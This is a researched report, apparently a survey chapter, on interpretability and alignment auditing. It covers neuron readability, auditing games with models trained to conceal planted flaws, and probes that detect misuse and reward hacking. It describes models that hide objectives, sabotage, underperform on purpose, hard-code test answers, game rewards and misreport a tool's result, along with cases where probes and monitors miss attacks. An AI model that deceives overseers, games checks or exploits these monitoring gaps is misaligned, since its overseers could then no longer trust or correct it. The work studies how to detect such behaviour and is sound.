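In autumn 2026 several researchers argued that the field had made its job harder than necessary. A neuron is one of the numbers that a feed-forward network computes in its middle step. In a standard design, the example model would have 40,000 neurons in each layer, or 4 million in all. Researchers had largely given up on reading neurons because they seemed to mix unrelated concepts. One well-known neuron in an image model seemed to respond to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Such cases were a major reason researchers built SAEs.

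In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks researchers misread this evidence. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

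Better tools, newer models and different definitions each account for some of the difference. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". A researcher who counts this as one function that expanded will get a higher score than one who counts three functions. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on such choices and on how many weak activations the researcher includes.

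*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, makes firmer measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those networks raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, a judge model was 95% accurate at telling passages that activated a neuron from random text. Replacing a switched-off neuron with activity simulated from its description undid 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

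The 73% result is more impressive because it comes from testing whether the description can do part of the neuron's work. The 95% result is less useful for monitoring because, at that accuracy, if a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, it will have fired strongly in only about 2% of the passages the judge picks out.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, provides further evidence for this. It examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" whether the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the writer of a Gospel. The neuron's existing automated label, which is based on when it fires, doesn't mention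 "John".

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE features, and used them to trace how a model reaches an answer. If these findings hold for the largest models, using neurons would remove some of the cost and some of the gaps. Neurons are already part of the model, so a developer doesn't have to train a dictionary to obtain them, and their contributions add up exactly to the feed-forward network's output. For the example model, using neurons could make a transcoder with trillions of parameters unnecessary. Short labels for both the positive and negative activations of all 4 million neurons would cost about $3,200 at the earlier price, although descriptions based on experiments would cost more.

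However, readable parts don't make the whole model simple. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep their loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token grew about twentyfold. If the example model needed 21.5%, it would use 860,000 neurons per token. A particular word may depend on far fewer, and tracing methods can help find them, but someone still has to work out how they combine. Studying neurons also doesn't explain the attention patterns.

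Rare failures are also a problem. Tigges and colleagues describe strong activations best, but a failure could depend on many weak ones acting together. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the findings serve one of the field's original aims, which was to anticipate problems nobody has encountered yet. A description based on text that researchers have already run through the model may not hold in situations they haven't tried. testingthewaters also notes that outsiders can't tell whether the results apply to models whose designs companies keep secret.

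Practical tests have given mixed results so far. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text in open models. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer may have only one or two examples of a newly discovered failure, too few to train a good classifier. In that case, a neuron that already responds to the failure could be a useful starting point.

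## Do internal tools find hidden flaws that questioning the model does not?

A developer who searches a model and finds nothing usually can't tell whether there was anything to find. Researchers remove this doubt by planting a flaw. They train a model to misbehave in a particular way without admitting it, then ask investigators who don't know the flaw to look for it. They call this test an auditing game. By giving investigators different tools and counting how often they succeed, researchers can measure what each tool adds:

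gain from a tool = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

Results from internal tools need to be compared with results from questioning alone, because investigators who have the tools can also talk to the model. If they succeed 40% of the time with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and 38% of the time by chatting alone, the SAE has added only 2 percentage points.

A person can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Most recent studies therefore use investigator agents, which can start from scratch hundreds of times.

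### A model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues set up one of these games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using the model from the previous section that exploits biases in the system that scored its answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5, which they say was trained in two stages. It first learned from invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The documents listed 52 biases that all such scoring systems supposedly share, from a harmless preference for chocolate in recipes to a harmful bias against advice to see a doctor. The model then learned to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an investigator has to find the objective that connects these habits, not just notice individual ones.

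Three of four human teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). Agents found it harder. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won 13% of the time. It often fixated on an early idea. The researchers then ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. For comparison, if n agents work independently and each has a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one is right is:

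1 − 0.87ⁿ

This gives 43% for four agents and 75% for ten. Most of the agents' reports would still be wrong, so a developer also needs a way to recognise the right one. The rates may also be too high for unfamiliar flaws, because the researchers had developed their agent on the same game.

Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and training-data search were both key to winning. But the SAE helped only when its training text included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such an SAE may be little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

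These successes are therefore weak evidence that investigators can find a hidden objective by examining the model alone. A developer has its own training data, but the relevant documents may be extremely rare, or the problem may not come from particular documents.

### AuditBench: 56 models and 13 sets of tools

Testing on a single model can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 different flaws in the open model Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They made four versions of each flaw, for a total of 56 models. Half learned their flaw from transcripts that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess. Some were trained only to imitate evasive answers, while others were also trained on confessions marked as bad answers, which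 made them more resistant to confessing.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 25,000 tokens in each run, which would cost about 13 cents at the price given earlier, plus the cost of what it read. It then submitted ten guesses, and succeeded if a judge model matched any of them to the planted flaw. This standard is generous, since a developer with the same list would have up to nine wrong leads to check. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

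#### Better ways of questioning

With plain chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It did well on flaws that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery. The best tools didn't look inside the model, but gave the agent more control over the input than a chat window does:

- Text completion has the model continue raw text, with no user or assistant roles.
- User sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer.
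- Prefilling supplies the opening words of the model's answer and has the model continue from there.

When the agent operated these tools by itself, its success rate stayed at about 35%. When an auxiliary model generated a varied set of prompts for them and returned all the results, the success rate rose to 58.0% with text completion, 53.2% with user sampling and 51.6% with prefilling.

For example, some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with them, and none of the white-box tools helped. With user sampling, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. Among models that had seen only evasive answers, the agent found the flaw in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents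 and 14 of 16 on the version trained on transcripts.

The 58.0% figure also depends on how the researchers planted the flaws. Text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Since all four groups are the same size, its success rate on the two groups trained on transcripts must have averaged only about 31%. A model trained on documents describing its flaw may produce similar documents when it continues raw text. A model whose flaw arose by accident would rarely have been trained on such documents.

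#### White-box results by training method

The agent also tried five white-box tools. Two were SAEs and the logit lens. Another was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The remaining two used steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations to change its answers, in one case towards honesty and in the other towards confession. The average results varied with the model's training:

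| How the model learned its flaw | Training against confession | Average change from plain chat with a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Evasive answers only | +6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | Evasive answers only | Less than 1 point, at about 34% |
| Documents | Evasive answers and confessions | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Evasive answers and confessions | −3.8 points |

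Across the four groups, the gains and losses nearly cancel out. Each group has only 224 runs per tool, so chance could explain part of the smaller differences.

The averages also combine tools with very different effects. Honesty steering reduced success overall from 35.5% to 22.3%. In the group with the 6.7-point gain, it lowered success by 11 points, so the other four tools must have raised it by about 11 points on average. Most of that gain probably came from activation oracles and steering towards confession, because SAEs and the logit lens helped little in any group.

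White-box tools revealed some flaws that plain chat missed. In the same group, the agent detected opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting, compared with 8 using SAEs and 14 using an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 runs using text completion or prefilling with prompts written by the auxiliary model, so better questioning found the same flaw at least as often as the white-box tools did.

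The models whose flaws were hardest to find had been trained on transcripts and on examples of both evasive answers and confessions. The average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### When an agent has the evidence and misses it

A tool can produce a useful clue without helping the agent find the flaw, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. For example, if a tool produced a clue in 80% of runs and the agent followed up in a quarter of those runs, its clues could lead to success in at most 20% of all runs.

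The agent never called text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it, which helps explain why the tool worked so much better when an auxiliary model generated the prompts. In other runs the agent used a tool but misread the result. One planted flaw made models write code that passed tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The SAE showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a direct clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

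Tools can also distract an agent. Models under honesty steering often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the agent spent its time following up these confessions. Petri, an auditing agent that generates and runs test conversations, caused the same problem. When the investigator read summaries of those conversations, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with plain chat. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the investigator mistook this for flattery even though the summaries described the pattern.

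The raw output of white-box tools was also too long and noisy for the agent to use directly. The SAE and activation oracle tools needed several stages of filtering, which the researchers developed on 12 of the models. A developer who buys or builds a white-box tool should therefore expect further work before an agent can use it well. Sheshadri and colleagues think agents may need less help as they become more capable, and much stronger models than Haiku 4.5 are now available.

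### When a model won't explain itself

AuditBench can't show whether a white-box tool reveals new information or just leads the agent to ask better questions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Pando* by controlling the explanations models gave for their decisions. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model with about 2 billion parameters, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. For example, a copy might receive ten facts about a car, including its brand, colour and horsepower, and use only one to four of them to decide whether to buy it. A third of the copies learned to explain their rule honestly, a third learned to confidently explain a different rule based on unrelated facts, and the rest learned no explanation.

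The investigator saw only ten of the model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to work out the rule behind them. GPT-5.1 wrote its best guess at the rule, and GPT-4.1 used it to predict the model's decisions in 90 other cases. The table shows how often the predictions were correct.

| What the investigator had besides ten decisions | Honest explanations | No explanations | Misleading explanations |
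|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| RelP, a related method | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing, which produces attribution graphs | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Questioning the models worked best when they explained themselves honestly. Gradient methods added about 3 to 5 points when the explanations were absent or misleading. SAEs, circuit tracing and the logit lens gave no reliable gain. The 90% confidence intervals extend about 2 points on either side of most averages, so even the gains from gradient methods are modest.

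Gradients help because they show how sensitive the decision is to each fact, which is close to what the investigator needs to know. The other tools mostly show which facts the model has read. Zhong and colleagues used each tool to score how important each fact was, then analyzed what explained the variation in scores. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation for RelP and 19% for ordinary gradients, beyond what the fact itself and its value explained. For SAEs and the logit lens, it explained about 2% or less.

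White-box tools helped more when the investigator had less other evidence. RelP added about 10 points when the investigator had only three decisions to work from instead of ten. For the most complicated rules, every method was right only 57–61% of the time, although RelP was still much better at identifying which facts mattered. It didn't reveal the exact thresholds, such as the horsepower above which the model would buy.

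Some of the gains might have been possible without looking inside the models. A simple program that searched for rules consistent with the ten decisions scored 77.1% when models gave no explanations and 78.5% when they gave misleading ones, nearly matching RelP. The program had an advantage because it assumed the right general form of rule. Even so, its results suggest that GPT-5.1 did not use some of the information in the ten decisions, and that gradients partly made up for this.

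#### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gain from any tool. Let D be the decisions the investigator has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision in that case. For an investigator that makes the best possible use of its information:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the model's decision, on average, once the investigator has everything else. Its unit here is the nat, and learning the result of a fair coin toss provides 0.69 nats. If a tool provides 0.005 nats:

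√(½ × 0.005) = √0.0025 = 0.05

The tool can therefore raise accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

The limit above comes from bounding how much the tool's output can improve a prediction. Suppose the investigator thinks the probability of a "yes" is p before seeing the output and q afterwards. Its chance of predicting correctly can rise by at most the difference between p and q. By Pinsker's inequality, that difference is at most the square root of half the information needed to move from p to q. Averaging over all the outputs the tool might give produces the formula.

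A tool can come very close to this limit. If it moves the investigator from 50% confidence in a "yes" to either 45% or 55%, with equal probability, it provides about 0.005 nats of information and raises accuracy from 50% to 55%. But more information doesn't always improve accuracy. If the tool moves the investigator from 90% to either 85% or 95%, it provides about 0.014 nats, so the limit allows a gain of up to 8.5 percentage points, but accuracy stays the same because the investigator predicts "yes" either way.

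The limit also explains why white-box tools couldn't improve much on honest explanations. If an explanation already gives the complete rule, a tool has no information about the decision left to add. But the limit applies only to an ideal investigator. A real investigator can gain more, because a tool may help it notice something it had missed in the evidence it already had. So a measured gain doesn't prove that the tool supplied new information.

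### The natural language autoencoder audit

The strongest result for a white-box tool comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who re-examined the model with the hidden objective in May 2026. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 different combinations of chat, training-data search, an SAE and an NLA. They trained the SAE and the NLA on general text without the invented documents.

Anthropic reports that investigators without access to the training data found the objective 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response and found descriptions of this as a known bias of scoring systems. In a separate check, some descriptions mentioned the invented Oxford study.

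The NLA could refer to documents absent from its own training text because it started as a copy of the flawed model, which had already learned from them. The test is still fair, since a developer auditing its own model would build the NLA in the same way. The SAE gave no reliable gain in any combination. As the previous section explained, it had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for biased scoring systems.

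Unexpectedly, the agent did worse when it could search more of the training data. When it could search only the early training data, it often found the invented documents almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. When it could also search the later training data, it mostly searched there because it assumed that misalignment came from later training. In that case, the NLA helped. The extra data misled the agent, much as false confessions did in AuditBench.

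The experiment shows that an internal tool can find a cause that questioning almost always misses. But even with the NLA, the agent failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers also chose the NLA's layer knowing that earlier work had located a feature for biased scoring systems there. A developer without that knowledge could easily pick a layer where the NLA misses the objective.

The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent found. It mainly helped the agent connect a behaviour it had already noticed to its cause, so the experiment is better evidence that the NLA helps explain failures than that it helps discover them. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and says it interprets the results cautiously.

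### Why do the studies disagree?

#### How researchers planted the flaw

Pando's training harmed its models in ways that may have affected how well the tools worked. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared 80 of these models with the original Gemma. On a test of chat ability, their average score was 86% of the original's, and some could give no reason for their decisions. Retraining all 80 with the same rules, using a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, restored much of the lost ability. The logit lens tended to become more useful on the models whose general abilities improved most.

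The finding is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that better chat ability made the rules easier to recover. But Pando's poor results for the logit lens, and possibly for other tools, may partly reflect damaged models. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 models with harmless planted habits. The logit lens revealed a model's habit more clearly when the model's general knowledge had stayed closer to the original's.

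Training a model not to confess can also change what white-box tools show. *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B*, a small independent test on the forum LessWrong, used NLAs to look for AuditBench's flaws. With one method of selecting tokens, the score on single-question tests was 0.40 for models with no training against confession, 0.31 for models trained only on evasive answers, and zero for models also trained on confessions marked as bad. In conversations designed to bring out the flaw, the score fell less, from 0.18 to 0.08.

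These results are rough, because the test used only five runs per model and gave the classifier the list of possible flaws in advance. But they suggest a developer can't assume activations will reveal information a model has learned to leave out of its answers.

#### Whether the model reveals the flaw in words

Wang and colleagues also audited 163 versions of a medical model with planted biases involving patients' gender, age or race. The more often a model's written reasoning mentioned its bias, the better an investigator did by questioning alone (rank correlation 0.79). White-box tools helped more with some biases than others. All three tools improved the results for race, but honesty steering worsened the results for age.

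Another experiment tested models that had not learned to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and cleared the two harmless ones. Five models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, but the result suggests existing audits can catch a model that misbehaves openly.

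Questioning can fail when a model performs badly on purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which investigators with only black-box access couldn't identify models that deliberately underperformed. A deliberately wrong answer looks much like a genuine mistake, so asking more questions may not help.

A newer approach combines access to a model's parameters with questioning. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes training adapters that make models report behaviours they have learned. The adapters identified AuditBench's hidden behaviours more often than any white-box or black-box tool in the comparison. An investigator needs white-box access to attach an adapter, but then reads the result as ordinary text. Because the method uses both, strictly comparing internal tools with questioning is less useful than it first appears.

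#### Model size and the investigator's skill

None of the four main studies varied model size while keeping everything else the same. Pando's models have about 2 billion parameters and AuditBench's have 70 billion, but the two studies also used different flaws, tools and investigators. Comparing their results therefore can't show whether white-box tools become more or less useful as models grow. The models in both studies are smaller than the example service's model, and much smaller than the largest models in use.

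The studies also used different investigator models: Haiku 4.5 in AuditBench, GPT-5.1 in Pando, and Sonnet 4.6 in the NLA audit. A stronger investigator could make better use of a clue from an SAE, but it could also ask better questions and need the SAE less. Zhong and colleagues tested part of this by having a coding agent spend about 25 hours and $600 improving the investigator in Pando. The agent tried 78 variants, but it raised accuracy by only 1–2 points over RelP and found no new kind of useful internal signal.

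### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Researchers usually plant a flaw by training a model intensively on one narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this changes a small, interpretable part of the model, while a natural flaw may be spread more widely. A planted flaw can also leave traces in activations even in unrelated conversations. For example, if a model has learned to keep a word secret, an investigator can search the activations at the start of an answer for a concept that doesn't appear in the prompt.

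*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kinds of tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. The researchers' program gave models real user prompts, picked out unexpected behaviours and edited the prompts to find out what affected those behaviours. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked about a computer function whose inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min", and it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 answers. When the program renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

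The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour, using either the transcript alone or the transcript plus an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of the tools improved its predictions for either model in the main test. Results were similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus. An overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to improve the prompts and settings for each tool also failed. A weak investigator is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

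The tools affected Opus's predictions, but misled it about as much as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but not the connection between them. A judge model found explicit statements of cause in the NLA's descriptions for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour. This is less of a problem with planted flaws, because an investigator can often find one by noticing a concept that seems out of place.

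Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't cover the cases where internal tools may be most valuable. Every behaviour in it had a cause that an edit to the prompt could reveal, and the investigator wasn't allowed to change the model's activations. A developer who wants to know whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so may have no simple prompt edit to try. Still, if a tool can't explain failures whose causes researchers can check, they have less reason to trust it where checking isn't possible. Barez and colleagues also call it an open challenge to get large gains from internal tools in automated investigations.

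An NLA helped explain at least one natural failure, in which a model answered English prompts in Russian. So the method can work outside an artificial game, but we can't tell from one success how often it would.

Some planted flaws may also be weaker than researchers intended. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of AuditBench's smaller models, based on Qwen 3 14B. Only seven showed their flaw in more than half of their responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. The main AuditBench results come from the larger Llama models, all of which showed their flaws more than the original Llama did. But researchers who count failed investigations need to know how often the flaw appeared, because an investigator may never see a flaw that rarely appears.

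These games probably favour white-box tools, because narrow training leaves unusually clear traces in activations and training against confession makes questioning harder than it would be for most ordinary failures. White-box tools still did worse than the best black-box tools in AuditBench, which counts against relying on them as the main way to discover failures. However, damage from training may make white-box tools less effective, at least for the logit lens, which worked better on models that stayed closer to the original. Researchers would therefore need to test a tool on flaws planted in several ways, and on flaws nobody planted, to estimate its value for natural failures.

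## When is reading a model's activations worth it?

Auditing games mostly test discovery. Once a developer knows about a failure, they still need to detect new cases and explain why they happen. Reading activations can help with both. Detecting cases this way takes very little compute, and the activations can supply evidence about causes that the transcript lacks.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that recognises one property from activations. To build one, a developer collects conversations that contain a known failure and others that don't, replays them all through the model and records the activations at one layer. Training then gives each number in the activation a weight, so that the weighted sum comes out high for failures and low for everything else:

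score = w · h + b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. If an activation had only two numbers, (3, 1), with weights (2, −1) and a constant of −1, the score would be 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 − 1 = 4 and the probability 98%. The probe flags anything above a threshold, which the developer sets by weighing missed failures against false alarms.

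In the example service, a probe needs 10,000 multiplications and about as many additions per token, or about 20,000 operations. The model uses about 240 billion operations per token, two for each parameter. Running the probe on all 2 billion tokens in a day would take about as much arithmetic as the model uses for 170 tokens. A thousand probes, each for a different failure, would add less than 0.01% to the computation. Storing a two-byte score for every token takes 4 GB a day, half as much as the text.

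The saving applies only while the model is answering. To search last month's log for a newly discovered failure, the developer would have to replay the old conversations through the model. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, that would cost $2,000 for each day of traffic. GPT-5.6 Luna could judge the same text for $290 in batch, so a small judge model may well be cheaper than a probe for old logs.

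Labelled examples can also cost more than the computing. With the first judge in the earlier calculation, people spend 31 hours checking flags for every real failure they find, so 100 real examples would take 3,100 hours. Artificial examples are much easier to get, but a probe trained on them may learn to recognise whatever makes them artificial. The developer can reuse the labelled conversations when a new model needs new probes. Replaying 10,000 of them takes 20 million tokens, or 1% of a day's traffic.

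### Probes in production

Google DeepMind uses probes in public versions of Gemini to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind them, which focused on requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper's probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model judging the same prompts.

The simplest probe design failed badly on long prompts. The researchers trained their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a judge.

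| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probe, average score | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Plain probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Probe the researchers selected | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The averaging explains the 99%. Suppose each ordinary token scores −1 and each token of a 50-token harmful request scores +10. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the request raises the average from −1 to only −0.9994. Using the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids this, but a long prompt is much more likely to contain a token that scores high by accident. If one token in a million does, this will happen in 0.2% of conversations with 2,000 tokens and 59% of prompts with 900,000.

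The selected probe takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as relevant, and uses the highest average. This prevents the surrounding text from masking a short request and makes a single stray token less likely to trigger the probe. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

A developer who tested the plain probe only on short prompts would have had no warning of this failure. Changing the design didn't solve every such problem. When another model rewrote the harmful requests as parts of a story, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

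Probes and judges work well together because the probe can handle the clear cases. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for the probe's score. They accepted the probe's classification when the score was above the higher threshold or below the lower one, and sent the remaining cases to a language model. Sending 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either detector alone, although the error bars are wide. If the example service sent 8% of its conversations to Luna in the same way, the judge's daily bill would fall from $580 to about $46.

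Anthropic has made a similar saving in its screening for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) started with a language model that read every answer together with its prompt. They then tried having a smaller model read everything and pass about 10% to a larger one. The smaller model used about 77% of the computing in that arrangement because it read all the traffic. Their final system uses a linear probe for the first reading and combines a probe with a language model for the second. It needs about an eighth of the computing of the two-model version and less than a fortieth of the original's.

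When Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on production traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. At the example service, 0.05% would be 500 flags a day, which would take 42 hours to check. If 27 of those flags were real, that would be about 5%, compared with 0.27% for the first judge. These figures may be optimistic for other failures, because questions about weapons are a narrow subject, while a corrupted file or an unauthorised action can turn up in any kind of conversation.

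OpenAI also uses probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, before a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026).

### Detecting reward hacking

A request for help with a cyberattack is usually visible in the text, but reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task properly, can be harder to see. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50–96% of attempts by three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for agents. Goodfire's examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution, so some cases may be less serious than tampering with a scorer.

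The researchers looked for an internal signal by comparing average activations on simple artificial coding examples:

direction = average activation with reward hacking − average activation without it

They then searched internet text for the passages that activated this direction most strongly. One described computers that manufacturers design to be fast only during speed tests. Another described an image-conversion system that cheated by hiding information in a nearly imperceptible signal. Since the direction came from code, these passages suggest that it represents a fairly general idea of gaming a measure. It is also likely to cause false alarms, because an agent summarising an article about cheating might activate it.

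Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, says its probes catch reward hacking that chain-of-thought monitors miss, and that they work well beyond their training data. If so, they would be valuable as written reasoning becomes less informative. The title of Goodfire's post goes further than this evidence, because a signal that accompanies cheating may not affect the decision to cheat.

The high rates also make this an easier detection problem than most. If half of all attempts involve reward hacking and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, 99% of its flags will be correct. With the same accuracy, only 0.27% of the flags from the example service's judge are correct. Probes may therefore be very good for cleaning up a training run in which cheating is common, but when a failure is rare, they may still produce too many false alarms for their flags to be acted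 on without other evidence.

### When simpler detectors do as well

Sometimes a model's output text is enough to detect a failure. In *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a post on LessWrong, a researcher trained a model with 500 million parameters on arithmetic problems and planted a bug in the program that checked its answers. Probes detected the cheating almost perfectly, but so did simple checks on the output, such as string matching. This suggests trying a text search first, although the model had learned only obvious cheats, so the experiment doesn't show how well either method would detect subtler ones.

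Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared probes, judge models and classifiers based on word frequencies. On six of nine tasks, a probe or a word-frequency classifier beat the best judge. The word-frequency classifiers don't use activations, so some of a probe's advantage over a judge probably comes from its labelled examples, which don't require white-box access. The researchers' main score gives equal weight to both answers to a yes-or-no question, so a high score doesn't rule out many false alarms when a failure is rare.

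Another option is to build the classifier from SAE features instead of the raw activation. Nanda and colleagues found this approach disappointing on unfamiliar data. This classifier can use only what the SAE's dictionary has preserved, while a plain probe can use any direction in the activation.

The SAE version also takes more computation. In the example model, running a million-feature encoder takes about 20 billion operations per token, a million times as many as a probe. Its advantage is that someone can see which features the classifier relied on, and might notice that it has learned to recognise computer code instead of cheating. The plain probe is better for a developer who has good labels and wants only an alarm.

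### Explaining a failure someone has already seen

A developer can learn from a probe's score that a failure has probably happened, but not why. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) gives much more detail. Using one to read every token of a 2,000-token conversation costs about $3, which is affordable for a case that someone has already picked out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe three such cases at Anthropic.

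#### Replies in the wrong language

This failure, described earlier for a reply in Russian, first appeared in ordinary transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's native language was not English. To check that this wasn't limited to one conversation, the researchers counted references to languages in the descriptions for five transcripts, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. References to the language the model later used appeared well before the switch, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

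That count makes it unlikely that the NLA was naming languages at random. The researchers later found mismatched training examples, which are a stronger check because they come from outside the NLA. Retraining without those examples would be stronger still, because it would show whether they caused the behaviour or merely matched it.

Once someone suspects mismatched languages, a program can search the training data for them without reading any activations. The NLA helped by suggesting what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the same idea would have been hard to reach with a tool that answers questions, since somebody would have had to think of the question. They also give more weight to an observation that wasn't prompted by a question. An activation oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian can produce a plausible answer from the question alone, whereas an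 NLA isn't given a question.

#### Misreported tool results

Automated behavioural tests, which used only inputs and outputs, first showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In the arithmetic case described earlier, it reported its own answer, 491, instead of the 492 that a rigged tool had returned. The model's instructions said that users couldn't see the tool's output, but they also told the model to report results accurately.

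A developer would want to know whether the model was lying or just relying on its own arithmetic, because the two problems need different fixes. The NLA's descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the wrong report. The researchers took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive anyone.

They checked the rest of the explanation with an attribution graph. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the original problem, before it called the tool. When it wrote its answer, the model drew on both this earlier result and the tool's output, but more on the earlier result. The graph is weaker evidence about intent. An NLA can miss things, so the absence of deception from earlier descriptions doesn't rule out a plan to deceive.

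#### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

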